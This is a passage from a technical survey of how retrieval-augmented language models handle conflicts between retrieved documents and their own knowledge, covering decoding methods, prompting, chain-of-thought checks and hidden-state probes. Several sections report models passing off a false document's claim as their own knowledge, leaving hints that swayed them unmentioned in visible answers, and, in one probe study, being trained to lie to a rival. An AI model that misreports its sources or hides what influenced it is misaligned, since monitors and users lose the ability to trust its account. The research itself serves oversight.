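Most work on these comparisons aims to change the model's answer, not to raise an alarm. In *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), Shi, Han and colleagues introduced context-aware decoding (CAD), which exaggerates whatever difference the document makes. At each step, it combines a token's score with the document, s_c, and its score without it, s₀:

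new score = (1 + α) × s_c − α × s₀

CAD then normalises the new scores into probabilities. Suppose the article raises Sydney from 0.08 to 0.38 and lowers Canberra from 0.90 to 0.60. Ordinary greedy decoding would still answer Canberra. With α set to 1, CAD gives Sydney about 81% and Canberra 18%, because the article made Sydney almost five times as probable.

On the name-swapped passages, CAD raised the share of answers that matched the passage to 37.7%, up from 9.6%, for LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta. This test counts the substituted name as correct, so a model scores well by accepting false statements. CAD also raised the model's accuracy on the unaltered passages from 23.8% to 34.0%, which suggests that the model had been underusing accurate text as well.

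Newer models make more use of the document without help, and exaggerating its effect can then do harm. On TriviaQA, a standard set of general-knowledge questions, Wang, Prasad and colleagues found that CAD cut Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 90.2% to 54.6%. Their alternative, AdaCAD, replaces the fixed α with the Jensen–Shannon divergence at each token, so that it corrects less when the document makes little difference. They tested both methods on the sets of contradicting and agreeing passages:

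| Decoding method | Contradicting passages | Agreeing passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| CAD | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

AdaCAD avoids most of the damage that CAD does when the sources agree, but it also loses more than half of CAD's gain when they conflict. This is partly because AdaCAD's correction shrinks with the divergence, so it is weakest when the context changes the model's output least, even if the sources conflict. In the example where Canberra stays ahead at 0.60, the divergence is only about 0.10 bits. AdaCAD then leaves Canberra at about 55% and Sydney at 43%, so the model's answer doesn't change.

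Averaged over models and six question sets, AdaCAD scored 14.2 percentage points higher than CAD and 2.4 higher than ordinary decoding. Part of its lead over CAD comes from using α = 1 for every question set. With α tuned separately for each of five sets, AdaCAD led CAD by 3.4 points with Llama 3 8B. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) also reports that CAD does 8.1% worse than ordinary decoding on average when conflicts are rare. The paper's method first predicts whether a conflict exists, then uses a different decoding procedure for each case.

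### Letting either source win

CAD and AdaCAD can only strengthen the document's effect. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, describe them as members of a larger family that can also move the answer back towards the model's own knowledge:

q(w) ∝ p₀(w)^(1−τ) × p_c(w)^τ

Here p₀ is a token's probability without the document, and p_c is its probability with the document. At τ = 0 the model decodes without the document, at τ = 1 it decodes normally with the document, and values in between mix the two. CAD sets τ to 1 + α, and AdaCAD sets it to 1 plus the divergence, so neither goes below 1.

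Their method, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), compares the model's highest probability with the document to its highest probability without it. If the probability is higher with the document, ARR sets τ to 1 plus the divergence. Otherwise, it sets τ to 1 minus the divergence. In the original example, the model gives Canberra 0.90 without the article and Sydney 0.85 with it. ARR therefore sets τ to about 0.5, which gives Canberra about 55% and Sydney 42%, and the model keeps its own answer. If the article had raised Sydney to 0.95, ARR would have strengthened Sydney instead, so the method can reinforce a false answer when a false text makes the model more confident.

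Jiang and colleagues tested this on questions chosen separately for each model. They counted a fact as known only if the model got all three versions of a question right, and as unknown only if it got all three wrong. The table gives the share of correct answers on 400 questions of each kind. The first three columns cover known facts with a wrong document, and the last three cover unknown facts with a correct document.

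| Model | Wrong document: ordinary | Wrong document: AdaCAD | Wrong document: ARR | Right document: ordinary | Right document: AdaCAD | Right document: ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.5% | 3.3% | 33.3% | 59.5% | 51.5% | 75.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.3% | 2.3% | 22.5% | 91.3% | 91.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.0% | 0.8% | 15.8% | 89.5% | 81.3% | 85.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.8% | 1.8% | 17.0% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 84.3% |

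ARR made the models much more resistant to wrong documents, but they still followed most of them. Three of the four models also lost between 2 and 4 points on learning from correct documents, although the paper's abstract says ARR doesn't sacrifice this ability. On Natural Questions, where the documents are trustworthy, Qwen's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 48.4%.

These scores require an exact match, so they also penalise answers in the wrong form. Strong correction made Llama 3 8B copy whole sentences and made Qwen stop early, turning "Greenland shark" into "Greenland". Some of the lost points with methods such as CAD therefore come from the form of the answer rather than from choosing the wrong source.

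Jiang and colleagues also compared four signals for deciding which way to correct. Checking whether the two runs preferred different tokens did little better than chance, and checking whether their divergence exceeded 0.5 did worse than either signal based on confidence. This fits Pham Van and Tran's argument that the size of a disagreement can't show which source is right, although choosing a source by its token probability also has problems.

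### Comparing written answers

A system without access to the model's probabilities can compare the text of the model's answers with and without the retrieved documents. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that generates both answers, then asks a language model whether they disagree. The system was 81% accurate on 100 examples. Its precision, the share of alarms that were real conflicts, was 84%, and its recall, the share of conflicts it caught, was 77%. With so few examples, the true accuracy could easily be several points higher or lower.

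This method misses the same kind of conflict as divergence does. If the model answers Canberra both times, the answers agree and the method doesn't detect the conflict with the false article. Comparing the closed-book answer with the article would reveal the contradiction, if the comparing model reads the article's claim correctly and doesn't substitute its own knowledge.

### Asking the model directly

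Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, asked the model whether a text conflicted with what it knew. They had GPT-3.5 write short passages about 9,083 subjects in 20 fields. They made a conflicting version of each passage by replacing a name, date or number, or by swapping the main subject for another from the same field. They gave the model one version at a time and asked for a yes or no answer.

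The paper concludes that models perform well at identifying conflicts, but the figures depend heavily on the prompt:

| Prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 99.9% | 14.4% |
| Question with four worked examples | 99.9% | 35.1% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| Four-step procedure that checks each sentence | 89.3% | 72.8% |

Under the first three prompts, the model was almost always right when it flagged a conflict. The absence of a flag was weak evidence that there was no conflict, since with the question alone the model missed about six in seven conflicts. The four-step procedure caught the most conflicts, but its lower precision implies a false positive rate of about 9%, compared with about 0.1% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, given equal numbers of conflicting and harmless passages. The harmless passages were also unusually easy because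 the model had written them. A real document usually contains true statements that the model has never learned, and the model might flag some of them as contradictions.

In a second, harder test, the model had to say whether the passage conflicted with its knowledge on the particular point a question raised. The prompt that scored best on the paper's combined measure of precision and recall caught only 47.4% of those conflicts. In a third test, the model had to give both the passage's answer and its own. It got both right in 3.1% of cases with a plain request and 56.9% with the best prompt. GPT-4 reached 65.6%.

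Fine-tuning raised recall on the first test to 93.0%, with 97.7% precision. The training passages came from political science and the test passages from geology, so the model had not just memorised the facts in the test. However, the researchers created the conflicts in both fields with the same kinds of edits, and the model may have learned to recognise text edited in those ways.

Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5 and may recognise more conflicts when asked. But newer models also left most conflicts unmentioned in the tests by Luo and colleagues, so a model's failure to mention a conflict is still weak evidence that its sources agree.

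### Does written reasoning mention the conflict?

Many current models generate a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some interfaces show it. A system could search that text for remarks such as "this contradicts what I know". The search would add little computation if the model was generating the reasoning anyway, but it would work only if the text reliably included such remarks when there was a conflict.

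*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote when they reached opposite answers to the same question. It used 200 PopQA questions and eight models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. One prompt introduced a false document after the model's own answer, and another told the model to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases, a model followed the document under one prompt and kept the correct answer under the other.

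The reasoning in these pairs was almost as similar (0.784) as in pairs with the same answer (0.817), while unrelated questions scored 0.140. In one example, a document called the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the same comet and his work as a guitar teacher in both responses, but in one it suggested that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and in the other it wrote that the claim didn't match what it knew.

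Jeripity Venkata concludes that a monitor should read the model's stated confidence instead of its argument. The comparison doesn't fully support this, because phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", where a model is likely to mention a conflict, were removed first. The result shows that the facts a model recites are weak evidence of which source it will follow, but not that the disagreement is missing from its reasoning.

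Stated confidence gave some information about which source a model followed. On obscure subjects, the models' average confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.98 when they followed the false document and 4.42 when they gave the correct answer. But Gemini rated its confidence at 5 in 91% of responses, so its ratings varied little. Across all prompts, Claude's confidence had almost no correlation with its choice of source. When the prompts that told it to use only the document were excluded, the correlation for obscure subjects was −0.587, and Claude was more likely to follow the document when its confidence was lower. A confidence threshold that works for one model or prompt may therefore fail for another.

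A model can also misreport where its answer came from. Among 2,263 responses that followed the false document, an automatic check flagged 3.6% to 15.2%, depending on the model, for presenting the false claim as the model's own knowledge. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest rate. In one response, it wrote that it had found that The Hague was a village in Nebraska, as the document implied. These rates are upper limits because a manual check found that about 40% of the flagged responses were false alarms.

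Models don't always mention a hint that changed their answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged its influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. For hints that gave a user's opinion, the overall rate was 53.9%.

A monitor that sees only the final answer could miss most of these influences. A keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap, 87.8% against 32.8%, and found that the visible answer almost never mentioned a hint that the private reasoning had left out.

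Even these rates depend on the classification method. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search can detect a mention of a hint, but not whether the response acknowledges relying on it. The experiments also used hints rather than knowledge conflicts. A model might discuss a contradicting document more readily than a hidden cue because the document is an openly supplied source, but the experiments didn't test this.

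### Cost, access and long answers

The methods differ in what they require from the model and its provider:

| Method | Extra work | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence at one answer token | One run without the document | Token probabilities |
| CAD, AdaCAD or ARR | A second calculation for every token in the answer | Full token probabilities and control over which token comes next |
| Susceptibility score | Runs with many contexts (600 in the tests by Du and colleagues) | Token probabilities |
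| Comparing written answers | A closed-book answer and a comparison | Text only |
| Asking the model | One extra question | Text only |
| Searching the reasoning | A search of text the model already writes | The reasoning, which some interfaces hide |

The run without the document usually takes less compute than the main run because its prompt is shorter. Getting access to token probabilities is often harder. Jiang and colleagues note that ARR can't work through interfaces that return only text, such as those for GPT-4 and Claude. If an interface gives probabilities for only the most likely tokens, a system can still estimate the divergence by grouping all other tokens together, as in the Canberra example. If it gives no probabilities, the system can sample several answers with and without the document and compare how often each answer appears. Ten samples of each would take twenty runs and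 could still miss rare answers.

All these calculations are simplest when the first token of the response identifies the answer. Du and colleagues measured only the next token, and they acknowledge that this fails when two answers begin with the same token, as "South Korea" and "South Africa" might. A model that reasons before it answers may not reach the answer for hundreds of tokens.

For most tokens in a long response, the divergence has nothing to do with the disputed fact. Wang, Prasad and colleagues found that the divergence tends to be low at the start of a summary, perhaps because models begin with generic phrases. They therefore keep the strength of the correction at 0.3 or above for long outputs. This helps AdaCAD use the document throughout, but the correction no longer shows whether there is a conflict.

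The comparison also has to use the same preceding words in both runs. Once the response contains "Sydney", that word is also in the input to the run without the article, and that run's later predictions may agree with the article. The evidence of conflict can therefore be limited to a single token. Averaging over the whole response would dilute it, while the highest value might reflect a harmless difference in wording. A system could instead split the response into claims and ask a short closed-book question about each one, but the computation required would grow with the number of claims.

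## Can a conflict be read from the model's internal states?

Comparing a model's outputs with and without the document requires a second run, and it misses contradictions that leave the answer unchanged. A probe, which is a classifier trained on the model's hidden states, could avoid both problems. It uses a hidden state that the model already computes while processing the document, and its training examples can include conflicts in which the model kept its own answer. Probes often reach accuracies of 90% or more on data like their training data. Their accuracy falls on other kinds of conflict, sometimes to chance, and it is still unclear to what extent they detect the conflict itself rather than something correlated with it.

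### How to build a conflict probe

Zhao and colleagues set the pattern in 2024 with two small models, Llama3-8B and Llama2-7B. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the model a question without a document and record its closed-book answer. Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding and put three worked examples in the prompt so that all answers had the same format.
2. Pair the question with two passages, one that supports the closed-book answer and one that contradicts it. Their main collection was NQ-Swap, the name-swapped passages that Longpre and colleagues introduced.
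3. Run the model on the question with each passage, and save the hidden state at the last token of the prompt for every layer. The model computes the first token of its answer from this position, so information about the conflict that affects the answer has to arrive here.
4. Label each saved vector 1 if the passage contradicted the model and 0 if it supported it, then fit a logistic regression for each layer.
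5. Test the probes on questions that did not appear in training.

With hidden state h and learned weights w, the logistic regression gives:

P(conflict | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · h))

A weighted sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for weights that make the correct labels probable, but adds a penalty for large weights:

loss = −log P(correct label) + 0.0003 × Σ |wᵢ|

The penalty pushes many weights towards zero. This helps because a hidden state in Llama3-8B contains 4,096 numbers, and a probe with that many free weights can easily fit accidental patterns in its training examples.

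In Llama3-8B, the probes did no better than guessing in the early layers. Information about the conflict appeared around layer 8 of 32. Accuracy peaked at about 90% at layer 14, then declined slightly towards the last layer. If errors are equally common on prompts with and without a conflict, 90% accuracy means one false alarm for every ten prompts without a conflict. Llama2-7B showed a similar peak at layers 13 to 14 on NQ-Swap and two other question sets. Zhao and colleagues also trained probes on what the attention and feed-forward blocks add at each layer. After layer 14, these probes did much worse than probes on the full hidden state, so the later layers probably add little new information about the conflict.

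The probes that Zhao and colleagues trained to predict which source the model would use performed best later, at layer 16 or 17. From about layer 20, a few numbers in the hidden state also made up more of its total size when the model was about to follow the passage. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model chooses a source after it has registered the conflict. The order of the peaks is consistent with that, but it doesn't show that the choice depends on the earlier signal, because each probe only measures what is readable at its own layer. Experiments that edit the hidden state, such as the one by Minder and colleagues, are better evidence of where the choice happens.

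*Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) also predicts an answer's source using prompts that contradict the model. It counts an answer as parametric if the model gave it without context, even if the answer is false. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) objects to training on such prompts because doing so conflates where an answer came from with how the model resolved a conflict. A probe trained only on conflicts may therefore fail to identify an answer's source when the document and the weights agree.

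### From factual questions to code

In October 2025, Bae and colleagues trained similar probes on Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained some probes on statements about capitals and Olympic winners, and others on programming prompts, which might state that a Python function the model had used no longer existed. On held-out examples of the same kind, the last-layer probes were 97.6% to 99.4% accurate for facts and close to 100% for code.

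The probe's high accuracy on code more likely comes from a difference in wording between the two groups of prompts than from a conflict the model has detected. In the smallest model, the probe was already 92% accurate at layer 1 and reached 100% by layer 6, which seems very early for the model to have compared the prompt with what it has learned about Python.

When Bae and colleagues applied the probes trained on facts to code, accuracy was close to 50% at most layers. These are the results for five neighbouring layers of the 8B model:

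| Layer | Tested on facts | Tested on code |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 96.7% | 56.5% |
| 19 | 97.3% | 63.1% |
| 20 | 97.5% | 80.7% |
| 21 | 97.7% | 72.7% |
| 22 | 98.2% | 50.0% |

The 80.65% in the paper's abstract is thus the result for a single layer. Someone with only factual conflicts to work with would have had no reason to choose that layer, because the last layer was the most accurate on facts. At the last layer, transfer to code was exactly 50%.

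Bae and colleagues see signs that larger models represent conflict in a more general way, since the best transfer accuracy was about 60% in both smaller models. But the largest model's advantage is smaller than the best scores suggest, because accuracy at layer 23 of the 3B model was 28.4%. Reversing that probe's output would give 71.6%, so the probe still separates the two groups.

It is also unclear what these probes learned to predict. Bae and colleagues say the labels record which source a response drew on, but their data counts suggest that the labels record whether the statement in the prompt was conflicting or true. They list 234 conflicting and 234 true statements for code, and about 67% of their factual statements are conflicting. A probe that had learned nothing and always chose "conflicting" would score 50% on the code data and about 67% on the facts. For all three model sizes,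 the probes got those scores at most layers in the transfer test and at the first layer of the factual test. Labels based on responses would have been split differently for each model, because the 1B model followed the context in every Olympic conflict and the 8B model in only about three-quarters. If the labels describe the statements, the 80.65% measures how well a probe detects conflicts, not how well it predicts the source of a response.

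### Checking retrieved statements one at a time

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, also from October 2025, presents ProbeRAG, a retrieval system with a built-in probe. GPT-4o splits the retrieved documents into sentences that each state one fact, and the system keeps the ten most similar to the question. The model then reads each sentence separately, and a small three-layer probe uses the resulting hidden state to classify the sentence as conflicting with the model's knowledge or not. The system marks the conflicting sentences, and the researchers fine-tune the model to pay more attention to them. This design assumes that the document is right whenever there is a conflict.

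The probe's training data came from knowledge editing, a field that studies how to change individual facts in a model's weights. MQuAKE, a dataset for this purpose, contains facts before and after an edit. The probe learned from 1,000 examples, with edited facts as the conflicting ones, and the researchers then tested it on three question sets made for retrieval:

| Model | MQuAKE | FaithEval | ConFiQA | SQuAD with conflicts |
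|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 97.3% | 86.7% | 87.5% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 96.5% | 82.8% | 84.3% | 79.6% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 98.4% | 87.4% | 88.8% | 82.6% |

Accuracy fell by 10 to 17 percentage points on the new data but stayed far above chance. This is much better transfer than Bae and colleagues found, but switching from one collection of factual statements to another is also a smaller change than switching from facts to code.

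The transfer test doesn't fix a weakness in the labels, which come from the dataset rather than from the tested model's closed-book answers. If the model never learned the original fact, the edited version still counts as a conflict even though it contradicts nothing in the model's weights. Every conflicting sentence in the probe's training data is also an edited one, so the probe may have learned to recognise implausible statements instead. In one example from FaithEval, it flagged a sentence that called faster building work a main advantage of testing designs in simulated earthquakes. That sentence probably contradicts what the model has learned, but it is also odd enough that the probe could have flagged it for that reason alone.

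The researchers did test whether the probe's output affects the system's answers. The answers scored 74.4 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the expected answer, with the standard probe, 61.7 with no probe, and 60.3 with a random probe (right 49.6% of the time). The standard probe's flags therefore carry useful information, but the test can't show whether they mark conflicts or just altered sentences, because detecting either would help equally on questions where the expected answer is in the altered sentence.

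### Reading the signal while the model writes

Reading the hidden state once, before the answer begins, is not enough for models that reason at length, because a contradiction can become active hundreds of tokens later. Tang and colleagues (February 2026) therefore built a streaming probe, which reads the hidden state at every token as the model writes. They tested it on three models that accept both images and text, two with 7 billion parameters and one with 11 billion.

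The probe assigns each token one of four labels: no conflict, text against the model's knowledge, image against the model's knowledge, or image against text. Only the second describes the kind of knowledge conflict that matters for retrieval. To produce that conflict, Tang and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and listed wrong answers in the prompt. GPT-5 then split each finished response into short phrases that each make one claim and labelled every phrase. The full dataset has 7,522 responses and about 155,000 phrases.

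A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.932 to 0.988, depending on the model and the label, and 0.984 to 0.986 for conflicts between text and knowledge alone. These figures use the highest score within each labelled phrase. The results for single tokens are weaker. When Tang and colleagues reduced the four labels to conflict or no conflict, the probe missed 46.6% of conflict tokens and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others.

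These error rates are worse than they sound because conflict tokens are rare, making up between 4% and 7% of the tokens in the three models' responses. In a 500-token answer with 30 conflict tokens (6%), the probe would catch 16 of them but also flag about 53 of the other 470 tokens. Fewer than one in four of its 69 flags would be correct. An answer of the same length without any conflict would get about 57 flags, so the two answers would have fairly similar numbers of flags.

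Pooling helps because the signal is uneven within a phrase. Tang and colleagues suggest that it concentrates at the word where the model commits to a wrong claim. The neighbouring tokens have the same label but carry a weak signal, and the probe misses many of them. Taking the highest score in the phrase ignores these tokens. The table shows how pooling affects the detection of conflicts between text and knowledge. Both columns use a threshold with a 10% false positive rate.

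| Model | Recall, single tokens | Recall, highest score in each phrase |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision (7B) | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Ocean-R1 (7B) | 81.3% | 97.1% |
| Llama-3.2V (11B) | 94.4% | 96.1% |

A typical response contained about 20 labelled phrases, about 6 of them in conflict. At these rates, the probe would catch nearly all 6 and raise one or two false alarms among the other 14, instead of 53 across the text. But these results depend on information that a live system lacks. GPT-5 marked the phrases after the response was complete, and the pooled score was the probability of the phrase's correct label, which the researchers already knew. A live system would have to find the phrases itself, and it would still raise about two false alarms in a harmless response with 20 phrases.

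Tang and colleagues also classified each whole response by the type of conflict the probe detected most often in it. For conflicts between text and knowledge, this gave the right type every time in two of the models. However, every prompt contained a conflict, and this method could only assign one of the three conflict types. The test therefore shows that the probe can distinguish types of conflict, but not that it can distinguish responses with a conflict from those without one.

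The data's sources could explain part of that success. Each type came from a different source and had its own kind of prompt, so a probe could identify the type from the style of the question alone. Tang and colleagues argue that the results are not an artefact of their data because the results were similar in all three models. But all three models received prompts from the same sources, so an artefact in the data would appear in all of them.

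The probe is meant to detect effective conflict, the state in which incompatible facts are active in the model's processing. But GPT-5 assigned the labels from the text alone, and its instructions defined a conflict between text and knowledge as a phrase that "follows or accepts incorrect assumptions in the instruction." Suppose the prompt names Sydney as Australia's capital and the model writes that this is wrong and the capital is Canberra. The contradiction is clearly active, but the phrase about Canberra counts as supported. A positive label means that the model has adopted a false claim, so the probe is closer to detecting which source the model is following, on data where the prompt is always wrong, than to detecting the conflict itself.

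There is evidence that the probe's scores are related to errors. Tang and colleagues used the probe to choose among the five most probable next tokens, favouring those it rated least likely to lead to a conflict. With this method, a separate language model judged about 30% fewer claims to be obviously wrong.

### Contradictions between documents

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues tested for a related signal, whether the documents in the context contradict each other, which can be studied without a closed-book answer. For each of their six types of conflict, they trained a linear probe at every layer to distinguish prompts with conflicting evidence from versions with consistent evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AUROC rose above 0.85 in the middle to late layers for most types. The main patterns also appeared in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

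Conflicts about time and conflicts between people or things with the same name became readable earliest, which Yang and colleagues attribute to explicit markers in the text. Misinformation and faulty inferences became readable later. Conflicts about time concentrated the hidden states along a few directions, while conflicts about names and levels of detail spread them over more. These differences suggest that the model has no single signal for conflict, so a probe trained on one type of conflict may not work on another.

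The model could not always handle a conflict that was readable from its internal states. Llama answered only 19.5% of the questions about time correctly, even though conflicts about time were one of the earliest types to become readable.

### What else could the probe be reading?

A probe learns any difference between its two groups of examples that helps it assign the labels. Topic is unlikely to explain the results of Zhao and colleagues, because every question appears with both kinds of passage and no question appears in both training and testing, but other differences between the groups are harder to rule out.

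A probe at the last token might respond to how expected the model's coming answer is, rather than to the conflict itself. If the model follows the passage, it is about to write a familiar name when there is no conflict and a substituted name when there is one. Researchers could test this by looking only at conflicts in which the model keeps its own answer, so that the coming answer is the same with or without a conflict. ProbeRAG avoids the problem because its model reads each sentence without the question.

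The probe may instead respond to unusual text in general. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) found that conflicting contexts make the last hidden state sparser, meaning that a few of its numbers account for more of its total size. The share held by the top 5% of numbers rose by about 0.06. But the paper links sparsity to inputs that differ from what the model has learned to handle, and longer contexts also increase it in the final layers. A probe could therefore separate conflicting prompts from others by detecting the model's general response to difficult or unfamiliar input.

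The probe of Zhao and colleagues may detect that a passage is odd, rather than that it conflicts with what the model knows. Its chance-level results in the early layers make it unlikely that it relies on a simple cue in the wording, but the model would also need several layers to work out that a passage is odd. Their results on ConflictQA, a dataset by Xie and colleagues, are more helpful. Language models wrote coherent text for both sides, so clumsy name swaps can't explain the signal. But the supporting text came from the model under test and the contradicting text from ChatGPT, so the two may differ in style.

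Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how far a probe can go wrong when two explanations fit its training data equally well. The experiment is about lying, not knowledge conflicts. A prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the true bit from conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true bit is always the same as the expected answer, so the training data can't determine which of the two the probe reads. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals the two are opposites, which means that for any probe:

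AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the expected answer = 1

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train a Gemma-2-9B model that gave rivals the false answer every time. The true bit was still readable from the model's hidden states in those conversations, where a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on the same states, so a low probe score doesn't show that a model has stopped representing the truth. The probe trained on both had about twice as many training examples, so including both kinds of conversation may not explain the whole improvement.

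A conflict probe faces the same ambiguity if every contradicting passage in its training data is also an edited one. Suppose a model has learned that Canberra is Australia's capital and, from outdated training data, that Andy Jassy runs Amazon Web Services. Four passages would then separate conflict from edited or false text:

| Passage | Contradicts the model | Edited | False |
|---|---|---|---|
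| Original article naming Canberra | No | No | No |
| The same article, changed to name Sydney | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original article naming Matt Garman | Yes | No | No |
| The same article, changed to name Andy Jassy | No | Yes | Yes |

A probe trained on passages like the first two could be detecting conflict, edited text or false text. Testing it on the last two would show whether it detects conflict or one of the other properties, but wouldn't distinguish edited text from false text. A probe that detects conflict should score the Garman article higher, while one that detects edited or false text should score the Jassy article higher. By Jayabahu's equation, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 for edited text on such pairs would have an AUROC of only 0.1 for conflict. The name-swapped passages and edited facts used to train these probes are mostly like the first two passages.

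Jayabahu's remedy is to train on cases where the candidate labels disagree. This is difficult for deception, because it requires labelled examples of a model deceiving someone. It should be easier for knowledge conflicts, because whenever a fact changes after a model is trained, a true, unedited passage stating the new fact contradicts what the model learned.

The remedy also has limits. Jayabahu tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, but only on one game with single-token answers. In most of the experiments the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may only have read a copy of it. The bit can also be readable without controlling the answer. When Jayabahu added the better probe's direction to Gemma's hidden states, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

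### How far the probes transfer

The studies differ in what their probes detect and in how far they moved them from their training data:

| Probe | Detection task | Model size | Widest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, all passages | Does a conflict exist? | 7B and 8B | New questions from the same collection |
| Zhao and colleagues, contradicting passages only | Which source will the model follow? | 7B and 8B | New questions from the same collection |
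| Bae and colleagues | Described as the source; the data suggest the existence of a conflict | 1B, 3B and 8B | Facts to code: about 50% at most layers, 80.65% at the best |
| *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* | Does a conflict exist? | 7B and 8B | Edited facts to retrieval questions: 79.6% to 88.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | Meant to find active conflicts; the labels mark adopted false claims | 7B and 11B | New responses from the same sources |
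| Yang and colleagues | Do the documents conflict? | 8B and 20B | A separate probe for each type |

None of these probes was trained on a mix of correct and incorrect documents to tell which source is right. The largest model tested has 20 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models in use, which have far more.

Similar curves from different datasets are weak evidence that a probe transfers between them. A peak near layer 14 on three question sets shows that a conflict is readable at that depth in each, but not that one probe would work on all three. Jayabahu tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B with 14 versions of a system prompt. When he trained a new probe for each version, the AUROC for the true bit in conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. With one fixed probe, it ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. In the most extreme case, the new probe scored 0.080 and the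 fixed one 0.986 on the same conversations, although both were perfect on held-out conversations with allies. A fixed probe can also do worse than a new one. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, probes trained only on the original task fell as low as 0.282, while new ones reached 1.000.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) proposes a stricter test for conflict probes, in which a probe trained only on NQ-Swap is applied unchanged to a different task. In that task, a model splits a text into separate claims and can write one that contradicts the text. If the two kinds of conflict share a mechanism, the probe should separate those claims from faithful ones. The paper also notes that the layer with the highest accuracy on data like the training set can transfer poorly, as the last layer did for Bae and colleagues. An alternative is to choose the layer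 where the averages for conflict and non-conflict examples are far apart relative to the spread within each group.

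## When the two disagree, can the system tell which is right?

A system that has detected a conflict can still keep the model's own answer when the document is right, or adopt the document's answer when the model is right. Reducing one mistake often increases the other, so a test in which the documents are always right, or always wrong, can't show whether a method chooses better between the two answers.

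### When the model departs from a correct document

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied hallucinations that occur in RAG even though the retrieved text is accurate and relevant. In these cases, the response contradicts the text or adds something the text doesn't support. The researchers distinguish these hallucinations from knowledge conflict, which only sometimes leads to hallucination.

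Their detector combines two scores. The external context score estimates how well the model uses the document. For each token in the response, the method finds the 10% of document tokens to which an attention head gives the most weight, and averages their last-layer hidden states. It then compares this average, e, with the response token's own last-layer hidden state, x:

E = (e · x) / (‖e‖ × ‖x‖)

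This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The parametric knowledge score estimates how much a feed-forward block adds from the weights. The method applies the model's final matrix to the hidden state before and after the block, which gives two provisional predictions, and takes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

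P = JSD(prediction before the block, prediction after the block)

A block that changes a provisional "Canberra" into "Sydney" gets a high score, and one that leaves the prediction alone gets 0. The hallucination score adds up the second measure over selected blocks and subtracts the first over selected heads:

H = α × Σ P − β × Σ E

Sun, Zang and colleagues acknowledge that both measures are rough. A block can change the prediction for grammatical reasons. Cosine similarity measures how related two tokens are, not whether they agree, so "Sydney" may be quite similar to "Canberra" even when the two answers conflict.

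On average, though, the scores differed as expected in Llama2-7B-chat. Of its 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher context scores in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones, and the later feed-forward blocks had higher knowledge scores in hallucinated responses. When GPT-4o checked the passage that received the most attention during a hallucination, it judged that passage to be the relevant one in 77.5% of cases. The model therefore seems to have usually attended to the right text but lost the information before producing the answer.

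To test for a causal effect, the researchers replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise, and separately multiplied the output of five feed-forward blocks by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of truthful responses significantly more than the same changes to neighbouring heads and blocks did. These heads and blocks therefore matter for truthful answers. The results are weaker evidence about how hallucinations normally arise, because a tenfold increase is far outside ordinary operation and the researchers didn't count new hallucinations.

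The table compares the AUROC of the better version of the detector, which scores segments of text instead of single tokens, with that of the best other method on each dataset.

| Model | RAGTruth: best other method | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | Dolly: best other method | Dolly: ReDeEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.729 | 0.746 | 0.711 | 0.795 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.809 | 0.824 | 0.721 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.709 | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.735 |

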